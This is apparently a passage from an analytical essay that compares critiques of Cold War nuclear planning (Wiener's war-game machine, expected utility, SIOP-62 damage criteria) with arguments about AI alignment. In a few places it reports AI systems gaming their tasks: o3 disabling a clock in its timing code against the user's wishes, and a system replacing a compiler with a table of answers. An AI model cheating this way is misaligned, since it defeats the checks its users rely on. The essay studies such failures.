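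Schelling's solution was less drastic. Weiner (2023) describes his "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. The game shows why a modest chance may be enough. Suppose that if the other driver presses on, there is a probability q of a crash, and otherwise he wins. He can expect

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

He loses 10 by backing down, so he should do it once q is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. The threatener gets his way without being certain to crash, but he must accept a real risk of a disaster he doesn't want.

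If the threat fails and disaster follows, the threatener will reject that outcome, but this doesn't prove a specification error, because he may have knowingly taken a gamble and lost. Any judgment has to cover the whole policy, including the cases where it works. The policy was misspecified if he would have preferred another available one, such as a bluff that would deter equally well and kill no one if it failed. It was also misspecified if the arrangement could launch missiles in circumstances he had never meant to include, such as a false alarm.

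Strategists had a reason to make such an arrangement hard to revise, since an opponent may doubt a threat if he knows the threatener can change his mind. This is the closest they came to the AI argument's fifth premise, that correction comes too late. The driver without a steering wheel can no longer change course, but he chose to give up control, whereas in the AI argument people lose control of a system by accident or because the system resists them.

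Philosophers disagreed about the morality of such threats even when everyone's aims were clear. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, distinguishes two groups who reject all-out nuclear war but defend deterrence. One group thinks some uses of nuclear weapons could be legitimate. The other defends keeping the weapons but thinks every use would be wrong, so it has to explain how it can be right to threaten an act that would always be wrong.

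Gregory Kavka (1978) argued that forming the intention to retaliate against innocent people could be right if it prevented a terrible offence, even though carrying it out would be wrong. But he thought that a rational and good person could not form such an intention, because he would know that he ought not to act on it. To deter the offence, he would have to corrupt himself deliberately, which would also be wrong. However, Kavka also wrote in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that an evil intention may prevent serious offences without harming anyone. Stating the objective better would not settle whether that makes the intention acceptable.

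### Whose values should an AI system follow?

Green's main complaint is still hard to classify. If the strategists' principal was the Air Force, which wanted deterrence, then Green had a value dispute with both, because he wanted disarmament considered. If their principal was the American public, the strategists may have made a specification error, because they wrote down a set of national values without finding out what the public valued. Green seems to have believed the second. He called the question of values "the primal question of deterrence theory" and thought that false claims of expertise kept the public from answering it.

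People who work on AI face the same problem, which weakens any sharp contrast between moral critics of the strategists and technical critics of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separated the technical problem of getting a system to follow a set of values from the normative problem of choosing them. A system might follow a person's literal instructions, their intentions, the preferences shown by their behaviour, the preferences they would have if better informed, their interests, or moral values. These can all conflict. Even a fully informed user may want to hurt someone, so a system can pass the test for specification error with its user and still do wrong.

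Gabriel also argued that the two problems are connected, because a method of building AI may make some values easier to encode than others. For example, a system trained to maximize a numerical reward may suit a morality based on adding up benefits better than one based on duties. Harding made the same argument in reply to Davis, that a method presented as serving any end may still favour some ends.

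He proposed looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. He considered values that many traditions already share, such as human rights; principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society; and ways of combining people's views by voting or similar methods. Each method leaves room for dispute about who takes part and how much each voice counts.

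Developers have to decide which values to give their models before philosophers agree on the matter. Anthropic published its answer for its Claude models in January 2026, in what it calls a constitution. The document names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should generally trust them in that order. The document sets a few absolute limits, calls for even-handedness on contested political questions, and does not commit Claude to a single ethical theory. Claude should also care about people who are not its principals, whereas the formula gave foreigners zero weight.

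Green could not claim that the values in Claude's constitution are hidden, since the document states them at length and gives reasons for them. He could still object that a company wrote it and that most of the people it affects had no vote on it. That objection would remain even if better training made Claude follow the constitution exactly.

Value disputes therefore exist in both fields, but the AI argument about proxies predicts harm even where everyone agrees on what they want. When o3 rewrote its timing code, METR did not need to settle whose values it should follow, because according to o3's own output, the user would not have wanted the change. Rapoport could not appeal to such agreement in his central complaint, which was that the strategists could get exactly what they had asked for and it would still be wrong.

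## Two lines of descent: Wiener's war-game machine and the maximizing agent

Norbert Wiener warned about badly chosen objectives in 1960, several years before Rapoport's and Green's books, and one of his main examples was a machine trained to fight a nuclear war. The strategists and AI researchers also both took the model of an agent that maximizes expected utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern. This shared mathematics is a different kind of evidence from Wiener's warning, because people can use the same formula without making the same mistake.

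### A machine that learns war from games

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. (The Wiener who wrote with Kahn about analysts' pitfalls was a different person.) He adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959.

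Wiener began his discussion of war with machines that play checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move as a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also pauses periodically to review past games and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat its programmer at checkers, sometimes with unforeseen tactics.

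The machine changes its weights, but the definition of winning stays fixed. This is harmless in checkers, where a player wants only to win by the rules.

Wiener thought it quite possible that people would use a learning machine to program the pressing of the button in a nuclear war. The machine would need a record of past wars to learn from, but humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars to train it. Weapons also change so fast that the record would be out of date before it was long enough. So the machine would have to train on a war game, as officers do, and somebody would have to write rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener warned, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

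Suppose, for example, that the rules award victory to the side with more missiles left:

| Policy | Own missiles left | Enemy missiles left | Result by the rules | Own citizens alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 100 | 100 | Draw | 200 million |
| Fire first | 30 | 10 | Win | 40 million |

A machine that learned from thousands of such games would learn to fire first, and more practice would only make it better at this. It could not use its record to correct itself, because the record omits the last column. Almost any government that saw that column would reject the second policy, so this is a specification error.

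The example matches the first of the five premises, that the stated objective is incomplete, and also shows why anyone would rely on such a poor objective. The country can't risk observing the outcome it cares about even once, so it has to train the machine on a substitute.

Wiener also stated the fourth premise, about unforeseen means. He thought that automatic programming keeps designers from effectively understanding many of the steps a machine takes to reach its conclusions, so they may not foresee harmful consequences outside the game's strategy.

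He gave most attention to the fifth, that correction comes too late. People steer by feedback, so they need information as well as the power to act. He gave the example of patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't sense the position of their limbs. Someone may likewise have a working off switch but learn too late when to use it. His plainest case is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

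Wiener concluded, in what is now his most quoted sentence, that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

At one point in the article, Wiener went further and compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience could not go together. This comes closer to the modern worry that a system will resist correction. He supported the claim with an analogy to Greek philosophers who dominated their Roman masters, whereas he explained in detail why slow human reactions and missing information matter.

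Wiener also distinguished his machines from the theory of games. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes that each player works out the best reply to the opponent's best reply, through to the end of the game, which is possible in tick-tack-toe but not in chess or war. Good commanders don't try to fight this way. Nelson fought boldly because he knew that the continental navies were inexperienced, and he would have lost this advantage by assuming that they would play perfectly. In Wiener's argument, the danger comes from learning under the wrong rules, so it doesn't depend on game theory.

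### What *God and Golem* added

Wiener took the argument further in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about cybernetics and religion. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 on a talisman and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions as literally as the talisman does. If a programmer sets a machine to win a war game, it will pursue victory even if this exterminates its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival. This is the second premise, that the system pursues the objective as stated.

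The book also contains a version of the third premise, which the article barely discusses. Wiener argued that a partial view of human purpose used to be fairly harmless because people lacked the technical means to act on it thoroughly, and that better engineering removes this protection. He did not explain, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later did, how a score and the true value can rise together for a while and then diverge.

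Wiener then asked who would write the rules of victory. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts, and the secondary damage could only be guessed. People who guessed that it would be low could present themselves as patriots. If nuclear war was pointless, generals and admirals would be out of work, and missile companies would lose an ideal market, since each missile can be used only once. Wiener expected many people to ask for victory without specifying what they wanted to keep, like the father in "The Monkey's Paw" who wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

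This passage belongs with the older criticism of the strategists because it blames the incomplete objective on careers and money. The machine then carries out the objective without detecting what is missing. Wiener's support for his claim that such machines were coming was weaker. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea, which is little evidence that either was.

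Wiener doubted that "failsafe" devices were a complete solution, because they protect only against dangers that someone has already recognized. Thaman's precautions against cheating models have the same limitation.

Wiener recommended using a human judge when nobody can reduce good performance to rules. His example was machine translation. One possible test is to have one machine translate English into Danish, have another translate the Danish back, and compare the result with the original. Wiener called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that each returned their text unchanged, for example, would pass it. He preferred to have an expert translator teach the machine, as a schoolteacher would, until it had perhaps absorbed enough to manage with only occasional help. Developers do something similar when they use human judgments of answers to train language models.

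The method depends on a judge who can recognize a good result, but Wiener ended the chapter by saying that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts".

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program and thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He replied in *Science* in September 1960. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what has been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He added that any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

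Samuel's point about the will is reasonable, but Wiener's war-game example doesn't depend on the machine having a will. Samuel's account even describes that machine quite well, since the programmer specifies victory on points and firing first is a subsidiary intention derived from that goal. The problem is his phrase "as specified", because people can specify something they don't want.

The claim that nothing comes out of a machine which nobody put in is true of most machines if it means that the program and the data determine the output. But it doesn't follow that people remain in control, an inference Wiener had objected to in his article. Samuel, for example, had put all the rules into his own program but couldn't foresee its moves. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that the program consistently beat Samuel by doing in seconds an analysis that would take a person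 years.

Samuel also believed that control would keep pace with capability, because people would have to understand a skill better than the machine did before they could teach it. Burck describes the one exception Samuel allowed, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. The article estimates that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and a cent a connection. But it also says the brain has 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, which would cost roughly $10.5 billion at those prices.

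The exception proved more important than the rule. Language models are not copies of the brain, but they are neural networks, and training automatically adjusts the strength of their connections according to results, so their developers don't have to understand each skill and write it down first. Nobody told the system in *SpecBench* to replace a compiler with a table of correct answers, or told o3 to disable a clock.

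The structure of Wiener's argument has held up much better than Samuel's, though Samuel better predicted what would happen in his own lifetime. Wiener wrote that checkers machines "most definitely" escape the completely effective control of their makers, but losing a board game is weak evidence for that. Others overrated Samuel's program too. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* explains that the program left a false impression that checkers was solved, so researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

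Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". Yet he praised the 1952 paper as level-headed, and in it Wiener had located the danger of machines in the way they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", as a war game with badly written rules does. In an alternative draft, Samuel objected to blaming the computer for human failings, but he also suspected that Wiener would have worried even more if he had foreseen how quickly computers would improve.

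Others had similar concerns at the time. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quotes, pointed out that human activity serves many motives at once, while a program works only on the problem someone has assigned it. He thought this unimportant where success is simple to define, but extremely important in military or moral decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, gave the example of a computer that plots a highway from physical factors without accounting for how ugly the result will be. They also worried that military computers would react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. Burck replied that such warnings were evidence that people would take care, and that military experts were already studying the problem of speed.

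### Who quotes Wiener, and for what

Wiener is now a standard reference in work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits him with first raising the concern. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) finds in his article what writers on AI ethics now call the value alignment problem, the difficulty of matching a machine's goals to human values that people can hardly state explicitly. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, discuss him alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has quoted Wiener's sentence.

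All three works quote the sentence about purpose without the war game that comes before it. Gabriel and Ghazavi also shorten the sentence, cutting the explanation of why people can't interfere. The shortened sentence is still true, but it reads like general advice to choose goals carefully. Wiener had also explained that the goal would probably be wrong because the machine had to train on a game, since nobody could train it on a real war.

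Some readers of Wiener do keep the nuclear setting. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a historical study, opens with the machine that presses the nuclear button. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the "nominal victory" passage in full. It remarks on how strongly Wiener overlaps with themes already familiar on the forum, including those in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on why wishes are hard to state.

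That reaction suggests that at least some people had the argument first and found Wiener afterwards. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper about AI in education, supports this impression by saying that AI practitioners largely missed the significance of Wiener's point about speed until recent advances, and that people have mostly disregarded his caution. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* says that Wiener no doubt influenced today's warnings, but cites nobody who learned the idea from him. So the citations show that later writers know Wiener's article and accept it as an early statement of their own view, but not that the field began with it.

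Wiener also probably did not take the idea from critics of the strategists. In an essay he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, quoted by Freethink, he already used "The Monkey's Paw" and predicted that machines would do what people ask for, not what they should have asked for. RAND did not finish its bomber study until 1950.

### What the theorem proves

The other connection begins with a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern added to their book on game theory. It concerns choices among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences meet four conditions:

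- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers any lottery that offers some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

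If all four hold, it is possible to assign a number u to every outcome so that she prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected utility:

Σ p(outcome | L) × u(outcome) > Σ p(outcome | M) × u(outcome)

The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, uses an example to show where utility numbers come from. A traveller can visit Singapore for certain or take a ticket with a 20 percent chance of London and an 80 percent chance of Cairo. She likes London best and Cairo least, so London's utility is set at 1 and Cairo's at 0. Singapore's utility is the chance of London at which she would no longer care whether she got the ticket or Singapore. If that chance is 60 percent, Singapore's utility is 0.6. The original ticket is worth only 0.2, so she should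 choose Singapore. If she takes the ticket anyway, no set of numbers can represent all her choices.

The numbers summarize preferences she already has. The theorem doesn't imply that she calculates anything or wants something called utility. It also puts almost no limits on what she should prefer. A president who cares only about missiles can satisfy the conditions, and so can one who never launches, because he ranks every outcome in which he has launched below every outcome in which he hasn't.

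The theorem isn't entirely neutral about ends, despite Davis's defence of game theory. Suppose someone prefers a good peace to a poor one, and a poor peace to a massacre. The theorem's continuity condition requires her to accept *some* chance of the massacre, perhaps one in a billion, to improve the peace. If she would refuse at any odds, she violates the condition. The theorem therefore excludes one kind of absolute moral prohibition, which some of the strategists' critics might have wanted to keep.

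The theorem doesn't establish the AI argument's second premise, because it doesn't show that a capable machine will have consistent preferences or that those preferences will be narrow. A thoughtful employee who uses common sense to fill the gaps in her instructions may satisfy all four conditions just as well as a machine that maximizes its score.

### How the maximizing agent reached RAND and AI

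At RAND the maximizing agent had more influence as an ideal than as a working method. Amadae explains that game theory combined a theory of competition with a way to rank every outcome on one scale, which let analysts build it into systems analysis and operations research. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later used the prisoner's dilemma to model President Nixon's choices in Vietnam. But Amadae notes that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s because it had not produced a science of warfare. The bomber study maximized ratios of damage to losses without assigning a utility to anything, and Wohlstetter denied that studies like his depended on game theory.

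People from RAND also helped found AI, but they brought a different model of choice. According to Burck, J. C. Shaw of RAND worked with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. It used rules of thumb to pick out likely paths instead of searching for the best of all possible actions. Simon also developed the idea of *bounded rationality*, that people with limited time and knowledge settle for a good enough option. The direct personal link between RAND and early AI therefore runs largely through Simon, a critic of perfect maximization.

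AI textbooks later adopted the maximizing agent. They defined the engineer's task as building an agent that chooses the action with the best expected result by some measure of performance, given its knowledge and hardware. The definition is useful because an engineer can apply it without deciding what a mind is. Reinforcement learning fits the same formula if the utility u is the system's total reward. In the formula, the reward that designers supply stands for everything they want.

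Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, objects to this last step. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote his warning that people may, "perhaps inadvertently, imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do, though he does not propose to abandon expected utility.

For example, a household robot is about to clear out an attic. It assigns a 70 percent probability to the owner wanting the boxes gone, in which case removing them would be worth 10 to her, and a 30 percent probability to the boxes being precious, in which case losing them would be worth –20.

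| | Expected utility if unsure | Expected utility if certain she wants them gone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the attic at once | 0.7 × 10 – 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| Ask first, and stop if she objects | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 10 |

A robot that is uncertain about its objective should ask before acting, whereas one that is certain gains nothing by asking and will go ahead if asking takes any time, even if its certainty is mistaken. Both maximize expected utility, so the difference in safety comes entirely from whether the robot treats its objective as settled.

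This works only if the owner knows what she wants and can answer in time. Neither condition would hold for Wiener's war machine, because nobody has the experience to judge its plans and it acts too fast for anyone to respond.

### Did Cold War rationality erase the difference between people and machines?

Amadae makes the stronger claim that the theory of agency supporting nuclear deterrence leaves, in principle, no distinction between human beings and artificial intelligences. Roughly, she argues that game theory made rationality a matter of following rules consistently. A person can follow a rule exactly without understanding its purpose, so a machine can follow it too. Two textbook authors, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, had already observed that both people and machines could make rational decisions in this sense. Planners could then imagine a command system that carried on a nuclear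 war by following complete instructions, even with no conscious person present to decide.

Amadae draws on *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, by the historian Paul Erickson and colleagues. They argue that in the two decades after the Second World War, scholars in many fields replaced human reason with a thinner idea called rationality. These scholars then looked for "rational actors" among business firms, chess players, the mafia, parents and children, computers and nuclear superpowers. Erickson and colleagues say that defining rationality in terms of algorithms appealed to theorists because it let them ignore the personalities, histories and prejudices of real decision-makers.

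This is right about the formal model. The four conditions apply to a pattern of choices, regardless of who or what is choosing, so a person and a machine with the same pattern are the same agent under the theorem.

The claim that the model made rationality a matter of *computation* is less convincing. The theorem shows only that suitable numbers exist for someone whose choices are consistent. It gives no procedure for making those choices, and a machine can follow a procedure exactly and still choose inconsistently. Wiener had pointed out that the full calculation in game theory is humanly impossible even for checkers, and that real game-playing machines use other methods. Erickson and colleagues' word "almost" also matters, because Hitch and others at RAND kept the distinction in practice and expected an official to weigh the analyst's results before acting.

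Amadae's complaint also differs from the AI argument. For Amadae, the danger is that decisions no longer require anyone to understand them, and the remedy is to insist that decision-makers understand what they are doing and why. That would not have been enough with o3, which cheated even though it answered correctly that its plan went against the user's intention. Amadae might reply that a machine can produce the right answer without understanding it. But the AI argument doesn't depend on whether o3 understood, since a system that did could still pursue the wrong objective.

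### What a shared model carries over

The maximizing agent is a model applied to both nuclear strategists and AI systems. A criticism of the strategists applies automatically to AI systems only if it follows from the model and the systems fit the model. Engineers similarly use the same equation for a weight on a spring and for current in certain electrical circuits. Anything they prove from the equation holds for both, but a problem specific to the spring, such as rust, does not carry over to the circuit.

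Rapoport's use of the prisoner's dilemma passes the first half of that test. Two agents, whether governments or programs, that each maximize their own payoff in that game will reach a result that both consider worse than cooperation. This would be a problem for AI systems acting for rival owners. But it could happen even if each system represented its owner's wishes perfectly, so it differs from misalignment. The objection to continuity passes too, for the same reason.

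Other criticisms depend on facts about the strategists. Rapoport thought strategists could calculate only by putting their victims out of mind, and Green thought they passed off political commitments as expertise. Neither claim follows from the formula. To make a similar charge against an AI system, a critic would need separate evidence about how its developers built it or how people use it.

The second half of the test is also doubtful, because strategists are not exact maximizers, and Maier and colleagues argue that trained models are not either. The formula approximates some of the behaviour of both.

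The two debates are therefore alike largely because they share a model. Critics in both speak of utilities, payoffs and rational agents because their opponents do, and the charge of narrowness sounds the same in both. But the theorem allows almost any utility function u, so a critic who calls an AI system narrow still has to find out what its objective leaves out and how strongly the system pursues what the objective includes.

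## War plans built to a damage requirement

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, was the first American plan to combine all the services' nuclear forces in a single attack. The Air Force had rejected RAND's turboprop bombers, but this plan went into effect in April 1961. Its objective was written in percentages, and declassified documents show what those percentages left out and how hard the planners worked to meet them.

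### From a paralysed economy to floor space

Before SIOP-62, each command planned its own strikes, and more than one commander often wanted the same target, according to *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy. President Eisenhower was also worried about the scale of destruction. In November 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, he heard about a retaliatory attack with one weapon for every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He replied that there was a limit to the devastation human beings could endure, and asked for the targets whose loss would "most economically paralyze the Soviet nation".

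The study Eisenhower then ordered recommended an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities, and he approved that mix in February 1960. His science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, wrote in his diary that to "prevail" in the study's sense would mean killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese.

Secretary of Defense Gates, in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, enclosed a draft of the resulting policy in August 1960. The attack was to destroy or neutralize the communist countries' nuclear forces and main control centres, and destroy enough of their major cities to paralyse the economy. The draft then set the standards that planners had to meet:

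- a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and major control centres
- a 90 percent probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space in major cities
- at least 75 percent assurance that the necessary weapons would arrive at the point of release.

Floor space is a rough proxy for a working economy, because a factory without electricity or workers produces nothing even if its roof is intact.

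General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command (SAC), also led the planning, and his new joint staff worked at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. They began with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut them to 3,729 installations, and covered those with 1,060 aim points. They scheduled weapons for each aim point until their calculations showed the desired assurance of damage. By April 1961, the plan called for the forces on alert to deliver 1,706 weapons and the full force to deliver 3,240.

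### What a stricter requirement costs

Suppose one weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. A target survives two weapons only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. Two weapons therefore destroy it 91 percent of the time. Against 100 such targets, the averages are:

| Weapons used | Targets destroyed | Added by the last 100 weapons |
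|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 200 | 91 | 21 |
| 300 | 97.3 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 99.2 | 1.9 |

If p is one weapon's chance of destroying the target and R is the required probability, the number of weapons n has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ R, or n ≥ log(1 − R) / log(1 − p)

If p is 70 percent, a requirement of 90 percent takes two weapons, 95 percent takes three, and 99 percent takes four, but no number of weapons reaches 100 percent.

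Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, in February 1961 that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double them. The formula gives almost exactly these ratios for any value of p, ignoring rounding. A small change in the percentage could therefore add hundreds of weapons to the requirement or remove them. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a study of how many weapons they would need against hardened targets at 90, 80, 70 and 50 percent. The formula gives less than a third as many weapons at 50 percent as at 90 percent.

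Power's staff exceeded the required 75 percent assurance of delivery. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) gives the average as 85 percent. For 202 aim points, the staff at first wanted 97 percent. If each bomber has a 60 percent chance of getting through, two are enough for a 75 percent chance that at least one arrives, but 97 percent takes four. With four, there is an 82 percent chance that at least two arrive.

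A second weapon arriving at the same target does not change the result of the assurance calculation, however many people it kills. McNamara noticed this at his briefing. He said that if planners aimed four weapons at a point to be sure of one, several would probably land, and the fallout could be "fantastic". Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the Navy, complained that the staff scored a miss as zero, although misses would also "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

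Assuming that weapons fail independently can make extra weapons look more useful than they are. If the map shows a missile site in the wrong place, all four weapons will miss it. The staff partly allowed for shared causes of failure by assigning different kinds of weapon, from different bases, to the same target.

McNamara also asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They answered three, each of 80 kilotons. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a yield of 22 kilotons.

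### Blast without fire

That answer was so high partly because the planners counted damage from blast and ignored fire. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the historian Lynn Eden argued that American planners did this for decades and therefore seriously underestimated what their weapons would do. Fire from a large nuclear weapon can destroy buildings well beyond the range at which blast would. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) illustrates this with Eden's scenario of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon on a clear day.

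Leaving fire out of the damage calculations raises the number of weapons a plan requires. Suppose one weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target by blast alone, and a 90 percent chance by blast and fire together. A planner who counts only blast will assign two weapons to meet a 90 percent requirement, when one would be enough. In 1961 the Army, the Navy, and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all argued that the plan would need less force if the damage calculations included fire and radiation.

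Eden's explanation for why planners left out fire is organizational, and it doesn't require anyone to have done so on purpose. The Air Force went into the Second World War intending to destroy particular installations with high explosive, so it hired people who could predict how buildings respond to blast. They produced tables and handbooks, which later planners adapted for nuclear weapons. Planners thought fire was unpredictable because it depended too much on weather and on what was in the buildings, so they funded little research on it, and it stayed hard to predict. Eden calls such shared ideas about what counts as a problem and a solution "organizational frames".

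The measure therefore failed in a different way from most of the proxies in the AI argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot uses up things its objective omits. The planners' measure left out part of the damage they were trying to cause, so they kept adding to destructive power they already had.

### The objections of 1960 and 1961

Kistiakowsky spent three days in Omaha in November 1960. In his report, *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he said that the staff were following their directives, that the plan was the best one could expect under the circumstances, and that it should go into effect. But he wanted the directives, including the damage criteria, reviewed before the next plan.

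Kistiakowsky was also unimpressed by the staff's claims to objectivity, which stressed their use of computers and a points system for the military worth of each target. He found so many steps of human judgment that the points and the calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". A Navy investigation concluded that computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting work. *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* describes a further problem with the points. SAC used one scale for military targets and another for cities, and the two were mathematically incompatible. The planners therefore invented a third scale, the OMEGA points, which Burke called an arbitrary judgment. They faced RAND's criterion problem again, because nobody knew how many steelworks were worth a bomber base.

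Burke also wrote that high levels of assurance were on "the flat part of the curve", where extra weapons add little, and that the plan should destroy targets once instead of several times. General George Decker, the Army's chief, thought more precise objectives would do more to neutralize the enemy's power to make war, with the same effort or less. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that with about 3,400 weapons going off, "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves".

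According to the State Department's *Record of Meeting Between Burke and Aurand* (1960), Eisenhower's naval aide, Captain Aurand, told Burke that what Kistiakowsky said had frightened "the devil" out of the president, who wanted to get the plan "right down to the deterrence". Eisenhower suggested giving everyone "one whack—not ten whacks", then using satellites and other reconnaissance to see what was left, and sending missiles from Polaris submarines to finish the job.

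Eisenhower's idea would save many weapons. In the example above, the first 100 weapons destroy 70 targets. If reconnaissance then identifies the 30 survivors, 30 more weapons destroy 21 of them, for a total of 91 targets with 130 weapons. The original method needs 200 weapons to destroy as many. A third round would bring the total to 97.3 targets with 139 weapons instead of 300. The saving comes from feedback, which Wiener thought essential to controlling any machine. It depends on reconnaissance and communications that still work during a nuclear war, and on having time to use them, since the enemy may launch its surviving missiles before the second round.

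Eisenhower had approved the policy but disliked the plan it produced once he understood it. This is good evidence of a specification error with the President as the principal, but it isn't conclusive, because he still let the plan go ahead.

The objection from General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, is harder to classify. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, retold by the National Security Archive, Shoup asked Power whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese in someone else's war was "not the American way". His reply seems to express a dispute about values, but he later argued in writing that the plan also departed from a policy Eisenhower had approved, which called for attacks on China only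 "as necessary". If he was right, the staff had failed to do what their principal asked.

Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that in June 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, about half the population, as well as 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Yet even if the United States struck first, the attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces that could strike back. Part of the reason was probably that high assurance doesn't help against weapons the planners can't find, and when they drew up SIOP-62, they did not know where the Soviet Union was deploying its long-range missiles.

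### Who wrote the plan and who attacked it

Military officers wrote SIOP-62, most of them from the Air Force. Blackburn (1960), in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, counted 146 people from the Air Force on the planning staff, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines. Civilian strategists of the kind Rapoport and Green criticized more often opposed the plan. Ellsberg compiled his own estimate of the deaths while working at the Pentagon, a few weeks before the Joint Chiefs produced theirs.

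The most detailed criticism by a civilian came from Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, written in September 1961, Kaysen (1961) asked whether killing more than half of the Soviet population was really an appropriate next step after the Soviet army had repulsed three Western divisions in Germany. He proposed a much smaller attack on 88 aim points, all bomber bases or missile sites. The plan needed 41 bombers to reach their first targets, so he allowed for 55 in case a quarter dropped out. He guessed that the initial raid would kill between 500,000 and a million people.

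Kaysen understood better than Power's staff what the President would want, and his plan would have killed perhaps one two-hundredth as many people in its first wave, but it still called for the United States to start a nuclear war. He acknowledged that some Soviet weapons might survive and that the outcome was very uncertain. Someone like Green would have objected that a less horrifying option might tempt a president to use it. So the strategists could fix much of what was wrong with the plan's specification without answering the moral critics' main complaint.

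### Bad proxy, caution or self-interest

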